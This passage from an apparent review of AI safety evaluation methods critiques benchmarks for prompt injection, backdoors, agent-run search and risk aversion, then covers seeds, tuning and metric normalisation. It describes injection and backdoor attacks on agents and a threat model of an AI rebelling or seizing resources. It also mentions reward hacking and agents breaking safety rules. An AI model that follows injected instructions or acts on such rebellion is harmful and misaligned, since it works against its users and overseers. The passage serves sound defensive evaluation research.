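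Pan and colleagues tested TAS on three benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, attackers put hostile instructions in the prompt (direct injection) or in data that a tool returns (indirect injection), or plant a hidden trigger (a backdoor). The table gives averages over four language models.

| Attack | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, TAS | Combined score, no defence | Combined score, TAS |
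|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 76.9% | 45.2% | 14.3 | 34.9 |
| Indirect injection | 48.6% | 29.7% | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 35.2% | 9.2 | 41.2 |

Without an attack, the agents completed 61.8 per cent of tasks with no defence and 63.6 per cent with TAS. The averages imply that TAS reduced successful injections by 41 and 39 per cent, but the paper's text gives 48 and 70 per cent.

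The combined score multiplies task success without an attack by the share of attacks that fail. These rates come from different runs, so their product does not measure how often an agent under attack finishes the user's task safely. For example, an agent might complete 80 per cent of ordinary tasks and defeat half of attacks by stopping when it notices them. Its combined score would be 40 per cent, but it may never finish a task safely while under attack. This matters for TAS because a run that ends in the fixed reply can count as a defeated attack without completing the user's task.

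Results on AgentDojo, the second benchmark, show why attack success rates should be read alongside task completion rates. With GPT-4o, TAS and a rival defence, Sentinel, both kept successful attacks to 5 per cent or less, but TAS completed 63 per cent of tasks and Sentinel 10 per cent. Two weaker models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B, completed only about one task in ten. Almost no attacks on them succeeded even without a defence, possibly because they were too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. The third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, measured only safety. TAS raised GPT-4o's score from 0.44 to 0.76.

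Pan and colleagues also cite false-positive and false-negative rates on AgentDojo as evidence that TAS judges risk reliably. For every method, the false-positive rate is exactly 100 per cent minus the task completion rate, and the false-negative rate is the attack success rate. The agent with no defence has a "false-positive rate" of 43 per cent even though it flags nothing. These figures add no evidence about the cost scorer. Its errors affect the evaluation just as a judge's errors do.

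To study the trade-off between success and safety, they varied the budget from 5 to 10,000 and, separately, the share of outcomes in the tail estimate. Larger budgets let the agents complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed. This is a proper sweep, but it measures safety by attack success rate, not tail cost. A separate plot shows lower tail costs under TAS than under four other defences, but it uses costs from individual steps and the same scorer that TAS uses to reject actions, which gives TAS an advantage. It would be a more direct test of the claim to use an independent scorer and plot the share of attacked runs that are finished and safe against the CVaR of whole-run cost.

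### Searching the runs an agent is likely to produce

Even a correct score describes only one run. Most agents choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different sequence of actions the next time. Many safety tests nevertheless run each request only once, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching the possible runs instead. Their program, BOA, considers runs whose probability is not too far below what is typical for their length. The evaluator sets this limit, which also keeps long runs in the search even though every long run is individually improbable. If $\mathcal T$ is the set of such runs, the safety score is

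$$S=\frac{\text{total probability of the safe runs in }\mathcal T}{\text{total probability of all runs in }\mathcal T}$$

Suppose an agent has two safe runs with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, an unsafe run with probability 0.1, and many other runs that are each too unlikely to include and together have probability 0.2. The score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A greedy run would probably be the safe run with probability 0.5, so the evaluator would record the agent as safe. The agent's overall probability of staying safe is a different quantity from the score, and could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 depending on the excluded runs.

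BOA explores the runs as a tree. It extends the text four tokens at a time, trying up to ten alternatives at each point, and a judge scores the results. It first covers a range of different openings, then concentrates on branches that look unsafe. When a branch produces a tool call, BOA executes the call in a test environment and continues from the result.

The experiments used 72 requests from Agent-SafetyBench, with up to ten minutes of search for each. On requests where greedy runs were safe for all four models tested, Llama-3.1-70B had a mean safety score of 0.88. The remaining 0.12 represents unsafe behaviour that one greedy run per request did not reveal. Search also gives the evaluator an unsafe run to study and its probability.

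It is less clear how much the search improves on ordinary sampling. Lin and colleagues say that for most models a search uses about as many tokens as 10 to 20 sampled runs, but their experiments compare it with only one greedy run. In the example above, 20 random runs would have an 88 per cent chance of including the unsafe run. Comparing search and sampling with the same number of tokens would measure the difference.

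Their description of the results also differs from the definition, because it defines the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe, without mentioning probability. BOA deliberately explores unsafe branches, so an unweighted fraction would make agents look less safe than they are. The amount of exploration also varies, from about 93,000 generated tokens per request for Llama-3.1-8B to 1,100 for Llama-3.1-70B. Each point in the tree requires five trial continuations of 100 tokens, so if the total includes them, 1,100 tokens cover only about two points.

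BOA does not measure task success. It counts a malformed tool call as safe because the call never executes, so an agent that garbles every call could get a perfect score. In its test of defences, an instruction to ignore commands in outside data raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 0.80 to 1.00 on seven injection attacks, but an agent that had stopped using outside data altogether would also score 1.00. Adding a success check to every run in the search would give the probability of each cell in the two-by-two table of safety and task success.

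### Risk aversion learned at low stakes

Some choices an AI system could face, such as whether to seize enormous resources, are too dangerous to test directly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark that tests whether the caution a model learns in small gambles carries over to gambles with astronomically large prizes.

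Risk aversion is meant to be a safeguard for systems whose goals turn out to be wrong. An agent that prefers a probable modest payment to a small chance of a very large one should be more willing to cooperate with people for pay than to rebel. The benchmark represents these options as gambles. "Cooperate" offers a moderate payoff with a relatively high probability, and "Rebel" offers a much larger payoff with a lower probability.

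The target is an agent whose utility for $x$ dollars is $-e^{-0.01x}$. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values equally:

$$\mathrm{CE}(X)=-100\,\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-0.01X}\bigr]$$

For the agent, a coin flip for $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of about $38, so it prefers a sure $40 to the coin flip but prefers the coin flip to a sure $5. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reproduces a question with higher stakes. One option has an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 and a 14 per cent chance of losing $70,000. The other has a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000 and a 22 per cent chance of losing $70,000. The second is worth about $679,000 on average and the first about $14,000, but the target agent chooses the first.

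Under this formula, the target agent's certainty equivalents for the two options are about −$69,803 and −$69,849, so it would pay almost $70,000 to avoid either gamble. It prefers the first by only $45, and the size of the prizes makes almost no difference. A model could therefore answer correctly by choosing the option with the lower chance of a loss, without having learned the intended degree of caution. The benchmark uses a separate set of questions to detect excessive caution. In these, the wrong answer, "Steal", offers an even more likely but smaller payoff. They serve the same purpose as harmless prompts in a test for over-refusal.

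Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2 per cent of the astronomical-stakes questions. Training used only low-stakes gambles.

| Method | What it does | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Adds questions with equally good options | About 70% |
| DPO | Trains on preferred and rejected answers | 52% |
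| Activation steering | Shifts the model's internal activity | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, including versions of Gemma and Llama. The learned caution carries over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but they consider it too inconsistent to serve as a safeguard. If an agent had an independent 70 per cent chance of making the safe choice each time, its chance of making it ten times in a row would be less than 3 per cent.

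A high score also doesn't show that an agent causes little harm, because the benchmark measures the model's attitude to its own payoffs and has no cost signal for damage to others. Suppose an agent can earn a sure $40 by deleting a customer's records, or accept a harmless coin flip for $100. Under the target utility function, the coin flip is worth $38 to the agent, so it will delete the records if it cares only about its payoff. The safeguard also depends on rebellion being the riskier choice. If failure is equally bad either way, and rebellion succeeds 95 per cent of the time while a deal pays out 90 per cent of the time, an equally cautious agent will prefer to rebel.

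The format of the question matters as well as the stakes. Dhoot and colleagues applied three of the training methods (supervised fine-tuning, tie training and DPO) to newer models, then tested them with parts of the familiar format removed. In some tests the model had to act through a tool call, and in others it divided a sum of money freely instead of choosing from a menu. On two Qwen models, the methods averaged between 46 and 57 per cent correct over four such tests. Without the menu, the trained models often staked the whole sum on the gamble.

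Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character, without any questions in the benchmark's format. The best of twelve descriptions scored 90 and 95 per cent on the same tests with the Qwen models, so a typical description would do worse. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One of the character-trained Gemma models was too cautious on every question where the target agent would be nearly indifferent.

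The effect of training may also depend on the starting model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between sure amounts and even-odds gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at all stakes, while four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, would give up about 10 per cent of the average payoff for certainty when that average was $10, and 24 per cent when it was $10 million. Training that makes Qwen3-8B more cautious may have a different effect on a model whose caution already grows with the stakes.

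Risk attitudes can also depend on who receives the payoff. In a gamble on 20 tokens or nothing, Kimi K3 was almost risk-neutral when the tokens were its own, with a certainty equivalent of 9.6 tokens, but more risk-averse when choosing for a person, with a certainty equivalent of 7.8. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers to these gambles may not predict whether an agent will exploit a flawed reward or break safety rules during a task.

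## Seeds, tuning and sample sizes in a fair comparison

One method can beat another because it is better, but also because its training runs were lucky or its designers tuned it more carefully.

### Why more episodes can't replace more seeds

A seed is the number that starts a training run's random number generator. It affects the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries, so training one method with ten seeds produces ten different agents. Testing one of them for thousands of episodes gives an accurate estimate of that agent's cost, but not of the cost of the agent a user would get from a new training run.

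Suppose the agents' true mean costs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$ between seeds, and one agent's costs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ between episodes. If an evaluator tests $n$ agents for $m$ episodes each, the standard error of their average cost is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

More episodes reduce only the second term. With $\sigma_s=5$ and $\sigma_e=35$, the standard errors are:

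| Seeds | Episodes per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 3.4 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 2.9 |
| 10 | 128 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 64 | 1.5 |

Twenty seeds with 64 test episodes each use as many episodes in total as ten seeds with 128 each, and they give a more precise result than ten seeds with 1,280 each.

The right sample depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to use one particular agent needs many episodes from that agent, but it doesn't need agents trained with other seeds. Showing that a method produces safe agents requires training with many seeds.

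More seeds can't replace more tasks either. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used 114 datasets to study agents that learn from recorded data. They found that the same algorithms could rank in sharply different orders on smaller sets of tasks, about the size of established benchmarks.

Prompts have a similar role for a language model. If a model always responds harmfully to 5 per cent of prompts and never to the rest, a test with 100 random prompts estimates the rate of harmful responses with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, whether the evaluator samples one response per prompt or 64.

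### How many seeds are enough

Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight methods with 20 seeds on the eight Level 1 tasks in CRAX and calculated how the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score narrows as seeds are added. Averaged over tasks, methods, and both return and cost, half the interval's width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five.

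Much of this early improvement probably comes from the interval's formula. With few seeds, the estimate of the spread is unreliable, so the usual correction multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. In Han's three-seed test of a harm budget, for example, the harm rate fell by an average of 3.5 points, but the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about −3.7 to 10.7.

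Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results because they found only small gains beyond five. Those gains can still matter, because the standard confidence interval is about 42 per cent narrower with ten seeds than with five if the spread between seeds stays the same.

The number of seeds needed also varies by task. With ten, half the interval's width was around 5 per cent of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle, but around 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about that size with 20 seeds, because some training runs failed to learn anything useful.

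Occasional failures also explain how a few seeds can mislead. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Suppose nine in ten training runs reach a return of 80 and the rest reach 0, so the true average is 72. Three seeds will all reach 80 about 73 per cent of the time, and the interval will then have zero width. Ten seeds would still include no failures about 35 per cent of the time.

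### When a method counts as safe

Suppose ten agents have an average cost of 23, with a standard deviation of 6 between agents. The average is below the budget of 25, so the method would count as safe in CRAX. However, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit for the method's mean cost is

$$23+1.833\times\frac{6}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 26.5$$

where 1.833 is the multiplier for ten seeds. These results don't show that the method meets the budget. They don't show that it exceeds the budget either, so the accurate label is "undecided". With the same average and spread, it would take 27 seeds to bring the upper limit below 25.

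Showing that a method meets its cost budget is hardest when the method adjusts to the budget during training, because its average cost often ends up very close to the budget. At this spread, it would take about 9,700 seeds to show that a method with an average cost of 24.9 meets a budget of 25.

A better solution is to train with a tighter budget than in the test. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 6, a method has to average about 21.5 or less to pass. If its true mean were 20, it would pass nearly 80% of the time. The evaluator should give every method the same margin, since a tighter training budget also lowers return.

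Even a method that passes can produce unsafe agents. If the costs in the example follow a normal distribution, about 37 per cent of agents will have a measured cost above 25. Tetteh and Fleming's stricter rule addresses this by requiring every trained agent to be within budget, but ten seeds are few for that purpose too. If all ten agents are within budget, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of the method's agents exceed it.

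### One setting that changed the ranking

FOCOPS had the highest return of any safe method on Point Push Level 1 in the main CRAX comparison. The methods used default settings from Brax, an earlier simulator, and those defaults suited walking robots without safety limits. Tomilin and colleagues later varied the settings one at a time, with three seeds for each value.

The most important setting on this task was PPO's clip setting. It limits how far each update can usefully change the policy. At 0.3, an update gains nothing from moving an action's probability by more than about 30 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 had a large effect on all three methods that use it. The results below are for training runs of 300 million steps.

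| Method | Return, clip 0.3 | Cost, clip 0.3 | Return, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which has no clip setting, had a return of 50.3 with its defaults in the same sweep, so all three methods overtook it. Under the strict cost budget of 25, only PPO-Lagrangian would count as safe at the new setting, but three seeds are too few to establish differences of a few tenths in cost.

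Tuning the coefficient that controls the size of FOCOPS's updates also raised its return, from 52.8 to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps. That leaves a gap of about ten points, which is too small to be conclusive with three seeds on a task this variable. The default settings evidently accounted for FOCOPS's original lead, but the sweeps don't establish which method is best after tuning.

The best values of both settings were the lowest ones tested, so even lower values might do better. A useful check from Omi and colleagues is to compare how often a setting falls near the edge of its range in the best 10 per cent of training runs and in all runs. If this happens much more often in the best runs, the range was probably too narrow.

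Small differences within a sweep are much less reliable. When Tomilin and colleagues varied one of PPO-PID's settings on Point Push, the returns were 38.2, 20.8 and 36.3 at values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A real effect could fall and rise like this, but chance is the simpler explanation. Changing the clip setting had a more convincing effect, because it was larger and appeared in all three methods. On Reacher Reach, the change raised their returns from 29–49 to 95–116.

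### Equal opportunity to tune

A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same settings. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly an agent is rewarded for acting less predictably, which encourages exploration. On Point Push, raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O to between 70 and 75, but reduced FOCOPS's return from 50 to 29. Using any single value for all the methods would therefore favour some over others.

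A fair comparison gives researchers an equal opportunity to find good settings for each method. Suppose two methods are equally good, their settings make no real difference, and each measured return has a standard error of 5. If researchers try three settings of one method and 30 of the other, the best measured return for the second will be about six points higher on average. Retraining both chosen settings with new seeds removes this advantage. But if some settings really are better, researchers are also more likely to have found one for the method with more trials, and new seeds do not correct for that.

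A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning runs of the same length, over ranges that suit that method, and then retrains each method at its chosen settings with new seeds. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) separates the two stages in this way, with 10 seeds for tuning and 30 for evaluation.

Tuning a risk-aware agent has to take both return and cost into account, as Sauté's results in CRAX show. On Reacher Reach, the setting with the highest return, 194.4, had a cost of 102.2, four times the budget. Tuning for cost alone would also fail, since the setting with the lowest cost on Point Push, 4.0, had a return of −5.1, too low to be useful.

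*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed rule to choose a penalty multiplier from eight values between 0.3 and 1,000. The rule first sets an upper bound at the largest value up to which return stays above 75 per cent of the return without a penalty. Among the values up to that bound, it keeps those whose return is no more than two standard errors below the return without a penalty, then picks the one with the lowest violation rate. The upper bound ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments, so a multiplier that suits one task may be far too strong for another.

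Publishing the rule and the sweep lets readers check the choice. The rule's weakness is that it accepts a greater loss of return when results are noisier, because their standard errors are larger. With a cost budget, an evaluator could instead choose the setting with the highest return among those whose upper confidence limit for cost is within budget.

Researchers disagree about how much tuning the multiplier needs. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced PID control because the ordinary update makes the multiplier oscillate and overshoot, which causes violations during training. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found Lagrangian methods sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez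 and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the performance of Lagrangian methods depends crucially on the multiplier.

In CRAX, by contrast, a tenfold change in the multiplier's learning rate barely affected PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal, where returns stayed between 34.1 and 34.5. But on Reacher Reach, the highest rate lowered return from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised cost from 24.0 to 28.3. These findings are compatible, since the multiplier's value can matter a great deal even when several learning rates lead to a good one. An evaluator should tune both the learning rate and the ordinary training settings on each new benchmark, as the ordinary settings made a larger difference in CRAX.

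### Choosing what to compare against

A large improvement may only reflect a weak baseline. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move without falling. Whenever a robot leaves a region the designer considers safe, a separate recovery controller takes over until the robot is stable. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training, with the standard deviation across ten seeds.

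| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 17,458 ± 1,950 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 ± 2,492 | 51,987 ± 7,168 | 1,753 ± 807 |
| CPO | 17 ± 24 | 838 ± 152 | 37,364 ± 4,787 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 ± 16 | 3,586 ± 2,515 | 12,859 ± 1,649 |
| SafeExplorer | 15.3 ± 14.7 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |

On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls than unconstrained PPO, but about as many as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Its advantage over those two was a higher return, 3,855 compared with about 2,750 for each. A comparison with PPO alone would have shown that falls can be avoided, but not whether avoiding them requires a recovery controller.

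The robots also fell while the recovery controller was being trained. Daneshmand and colleagues report that counting all of those falls against a single training run shrinks the reduction in falls compared with PPO from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. The larger figures apply only to someone who already has a recovery controller.

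A test of how the agent should learn from recovery data gave an adapted version of Recovery RL the same controller as SafeExplorer. This isolates the effect of SafeExplorer's learning rule but provides little evidence about the original Recovery RL, which uses a different kind of training algorithm.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met their limit of 0.05 falls per episode on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on the other robots, with CPO reaching 0.96 on Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues rule out poor tuning as the cause. Success on HalfCheetah, the easiest robot, is weak evidence for that conclusion because the best settings can differ between tasks. A separate hyperparameter sweep for each method on each robot would test it more directly.

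They did tune one of SafeExplorer's own settings with safety in mind, the one that controls how strongly the agent imitates the recovery controller. On HalfCheetah, a value of 0.01 gave the highest return but led to 142 falls, so they chose 0.001, which led to 33.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

A few extreme runs can dominate an average. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, helped to popularise the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(n)}$ are the results in ascending order and $k$ is $n/4$ rounded down, it is

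$$\mathrm{IQM}=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(j)}$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reran a three-seed comparison with six more seeds. Of the nine seeds, it drops the two best and two worst and averages the other five.

Evaluators usually report the interquartile mean with a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. For each task, they randomly draw as many runs as the original sample had, with replacement. They then calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn runs across all tasks. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Drawing separately within each task keeps every task equally represented.

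Agarwal and colleagues warn that bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow with three runs. One reason is that a bootstrap sample can only contain results from the original runs, so if none of those runs failed, no bootstrap sample will include a failure.

The interquartile mean has a more serious problem as a measure of safety, because the runs it drops may be the dangerous ones. Suppose eight of ten agents have a cost of 15 and the other two have a cost of 150. The mean cost is 42, well over a budget of 25, but the interquartile mean is 15. The adapted Recovery RL's result on HalfCheetah, 1,298 ± 2,492 falls, may be a real example. Nine runs with 510 falls and one with 8,390 would produce those figures, and their interquartile mean would be 510.

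Pooling runs across tasks can hide even more failures. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes the interquartile mean as the average of the middle half of all runs across seeds and tasks. With eight tasks and ten seeds per task, it drops the 20 worst of 80 runs, so a method could fail with every seed on two tasks without any of those runs entering the average.

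Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Position* a measure that includes the worst results when reliability matters, and they use the ordinary mean for that reason. An evaluator can still report the interquartile mean of return to describe typical performance. The safety results should include the mean over all seeds, the worst seed and the share of seeds over budget. A trade-off plot should use the same agents on both axes. If the evaluator trims return and cost separately, the agents with the highest returns drop out of one average and those with the highest costs drop out of the other, so the plotted point may not describe any actual group of agents.

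Daneshmand and colleagues avoid some of these problems because their tables give the mean and standard deviation over all ten seeds, although their plots use interquartile means. On Ant, for instance, SafeExplorer and CPO averaged a similar number of falls, but SafeExplorer's standard deviation was almost five times as large, so its worst runs were probably much worse than CPO's.

Daneshmand and colleagues also count how many times an agent falls before it first reaches a given return. Some agents never reach it, and leaving them out would make a method that rarely succeeds look safe, so beside each result they show how many of the ten seeds succeeded. At the lowest return they plotted for HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded with all ten seeds after about one fall each, while SafeExplorer succeeded with nine seeds after about eight falls each.

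### The cost of a rigorous comparison

Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable benchmarking often takes more computing than researchers have. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on fourteen small tasks to establish their true performance. They drew samples of between 10 and 1,000 runs and checked how often the 95 per cent bootstrap intervals missed the true value. With all tasks weighted equally, the intervals were unreliable below about 50 to 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Many influential papers use one, three or five seeds. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reaching a reliable number would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

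Faster simulators reduce this problem but don't remove it. The main CRAX evaluation took two weeks with ten seeds, so 100 seeds would take about 20 weeks on the same processor, compared with nearly ten years on Safety-Gymnasium. But a trade-off curve with six budgets would take more than two years on CRAX, before any tuning. Faster simulators also don't help with physical robots, or with language models whose training uses most of the compute.

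Jordan and colleagues suggest supplementing benchmarks with controlled experiments that test why a method works. Some of these need far fewer runs because the effect is large. In SafeExplorer, for example, the agent imitates the recovery controller only after a successful recovery. On Ant, all ten seeds reached the target return with this rule, while at most two of ten did in any version without it. If the rule made no difference and 12 of 20 runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that those 12 would include all ten runs with the rule is about 1 in 2,800.

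Even a large effect can shrink with more seeds. In a five-seed experiment on HalfCheetah, another component of SafeExplorer appeared to raise return from 1,982 to 3,870. A batch of ten seeds with the component averaged only 2,608, which would reduce the gain from 1,888 to 626 if the return without it stayed at 1,982.

Evaluators can save computing by running a few seeds everywhere and adding more only where the result is undecided. They need to fix the stopping rule in advance, though, because adding seeds until the upper confidence limit falls below the budget gives an unsafe method repeated chances to pass.

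## Comparing methods across the three domains

A step into lava, a robot's contact with a hazard and a toxic reply have no common unit of harm. An evaluator can express all three as violation rates, but how serious a given rate is depends on the harm. A warehouse robot that brushes against a hazard in 5 per cent of episodes may be acceptable, but a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions in 5 per cent of replies would not be.

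Researchers usually change a method when they apply it to a new domain. A gridworld agent can store a value for every square, a robot needs a neural network, and a language model learns from another model's scores. If a method does well in gridworlds and badly on robots, the cause could be the new domain or the changes to the method.

### The closest existing studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test one risk-aware method in all three domains. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, come closest. Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost function from people's comparisons of episodes and from labels marking each episode as safe or unsafe. They tested it on six robot tasks, two highway-driving tasks and the fine-tuning of a small Llama model. They did not include a gridworld, and they call the language experiments preliminary.

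*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) covers gridworlds and text but not continuous control. It tests EPO-Safe, a method in which a language model attempts a task several times and then reflects on the results, including simple warnings of danger. Claude Sonnet ended with a median of zero warnings on all five gridworlds, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on four. On five text scenarios modelled on the gridworlds, both reached zero by the second round. Each model had five attempts per round on the text scenarios but only three on the gridworlds, so the results don't show which version is harder.

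Other studies cover both gridworlds and control. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses tables of values in a maze and a cliff-walking task, then neural networks to land a simulated spacecraft and balance a pole. Lin and colleagues instead kept their table-based method and simplified the CarGoal driving task. Each decision in the simplified task is a whole manoeuvre towards a neighbouring point, so the result provides little evidence about steering the original car moment by moment.

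### Checking that a rewritten method is the same method

Two algorithms can share a mathematical framework and still be different methods. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst case in a set of possible objectives:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\xi\in\Xi} f_{\xi}(\lambda_{\theta})$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\lambda_\theta$ measures how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, and $f_\xi$ is the objective to minimise under the assumption $\xi$. The problem is reward-robust learning if $\xi$ is an unknown reward function, and constrained reinforcement learning if $\xi$ is a set of Lagrange multipliers. The framework is so broad that knowing an algorithm fits it does little to predict how the algorithm behaves. Liu and colleagues used one algorithm for language-model safety and another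 for exploration, where the first algorithm could cycle without converging.

A shared name can also mislead. Li and colleagues adapted Safe RLHF, a language-model method, to robots and helpfully renamed it PPO-BT after the part they kept, the Bradley-Terry model of preferences used to learn costs. On three navigation tasks, PPO-BT exceeded its budget by 20 to 35 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that the preference model underestimates the average cost because one collision often leads to others, which gives a few episodes very high costs.

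A single reply from a language model has no such chain of collisions, so PPO-BT's failure on robots is weak evidence against Safe RLHF in its original domain. In the language test, Safe RLHF had a cost of −2.97 and PbCRL had a cost of −3.03, where lower is safer. That test can't confirm or refute the explanation, because it has no true cost to compare with the learned one.

To show that two versions are the same method, an evaluator should first list the parts that define the method. For a Lagrangian method, these are the limit on cost and the rule that adjusts the multiplier. The network and the base algorithm can change between domains, as long as all the methods within a domain share them. For example, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, builds every method on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) with the same network size. PPO would be a practical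 base for all three domains, since it can train a table of action probabilities, a robot controller or a language model.

The evaluator can then switch off the part that handles risk. The method in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* becomes an earlier CVaR method when the weight on its new term is zero. A Lagrangian method with its multiplier fixed at zero should match its base algorithm in every domain. If it doesn't, rewriting the method changed something besides how it handles risk.

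A method can pass this check even if its risk control doesn't work. In Han's language-model experiments, GRPO's rescaling of rewards cancelled the effect of a rising multiplier. This fault would not appear with the multiplier at zero. The evaluator should also tighten the budget in each domain and confirm that the measured cost falls.

The most direct way to compare versions of a method is to run them all on one small board. AI Safety Gridworlds can present the same position as numbers for a conventional agent or as text characters, which Çağatan and Zhao gave to language models. Every version faces the same penalties and has the same exact optimum. A language model may still lose points by misreading the board, so the test should also include the same model without risk-aware training.

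### Dividing by the unconstrained agent

Once the methods match, the evaluator needs a common scale for the results. GUARD divides each method's results by those of TRPO trained on reward alone:

$$\tilde R=\min\left(\frac{R}{R_{\text{TRPO}}},\,1\right),\qquad \tilde C=\frac{C}{C_{\text{TRPO}}}$$

An agent with 80 per cent of TRPO's return and 20 per cent of its cost scores 0.8 for return and 0.2 for cost. The calculation doesn't use a cost budget, which suits GUARD because all its methods have a cost target of zero.

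This scale assumes that the unconstrained agent's return is a good measure of the return achievable on the task. In CRAX's Point Goal Level 2, FOCOPS had more than twice the return of unconstrained PPO. With PPO as the reference, GUARD's cap would give both agents a score of 1.

Comparing ratios of returns across tasks also requires zero to mean the same thing on every task. When some returns are negative, Zhao and colleagues shift all of them above zero, based on the lowest return in the experiment. Suppose TRPO has a return of 10, method A has 5 and method B has −5. If the shift moves the lowest return to zero, A's return becomes 10 and TRPO's becomes 15, so A scores 10/15, or 0.67. Adding a method with a return of −20 raises A's score to 25/30, or 0.83, although A hasn't changed.

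Language-model scores make the problem worse because they can be negative. In Li and colleagues' language test, ordinary PPO had a cost of −0.57. Dividing by it gives normalised costs of 5.2 for Safe RLHF, 5.3 for PbCRL and −1.9 for RLSF. RLSF was the least safe, with a raw cost of 1.10, but it appears the safest because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. Harm rates avoid this because they have a natural zero, but the ratio becomes unstable if the reference model is almost never harmful.

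A lower ratio of a method's cost to TRPO's does not always mean less harm. Zhao and colleagues report that most methods behave more safely when "ghosts" that chase the robot replace fixed hazards. However, TRPO's cost rises in that setting. If TRPO's cost rose from 10 to 50 and another method's from 5 to 10, the other method's ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 even though its cost had doubled.

### Dividing by the budget

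Offline safe reinforcement learning trains agents on recorded episodes, without further trial and error. Its usual convention sets the safety limit at 1. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, give the formulas as

$$\tilde R=\frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad \tilde C=\frac{C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed, $d$ is the budget and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A normalised cost of 0.8 means that the agent used about 80 per cent of its budget.

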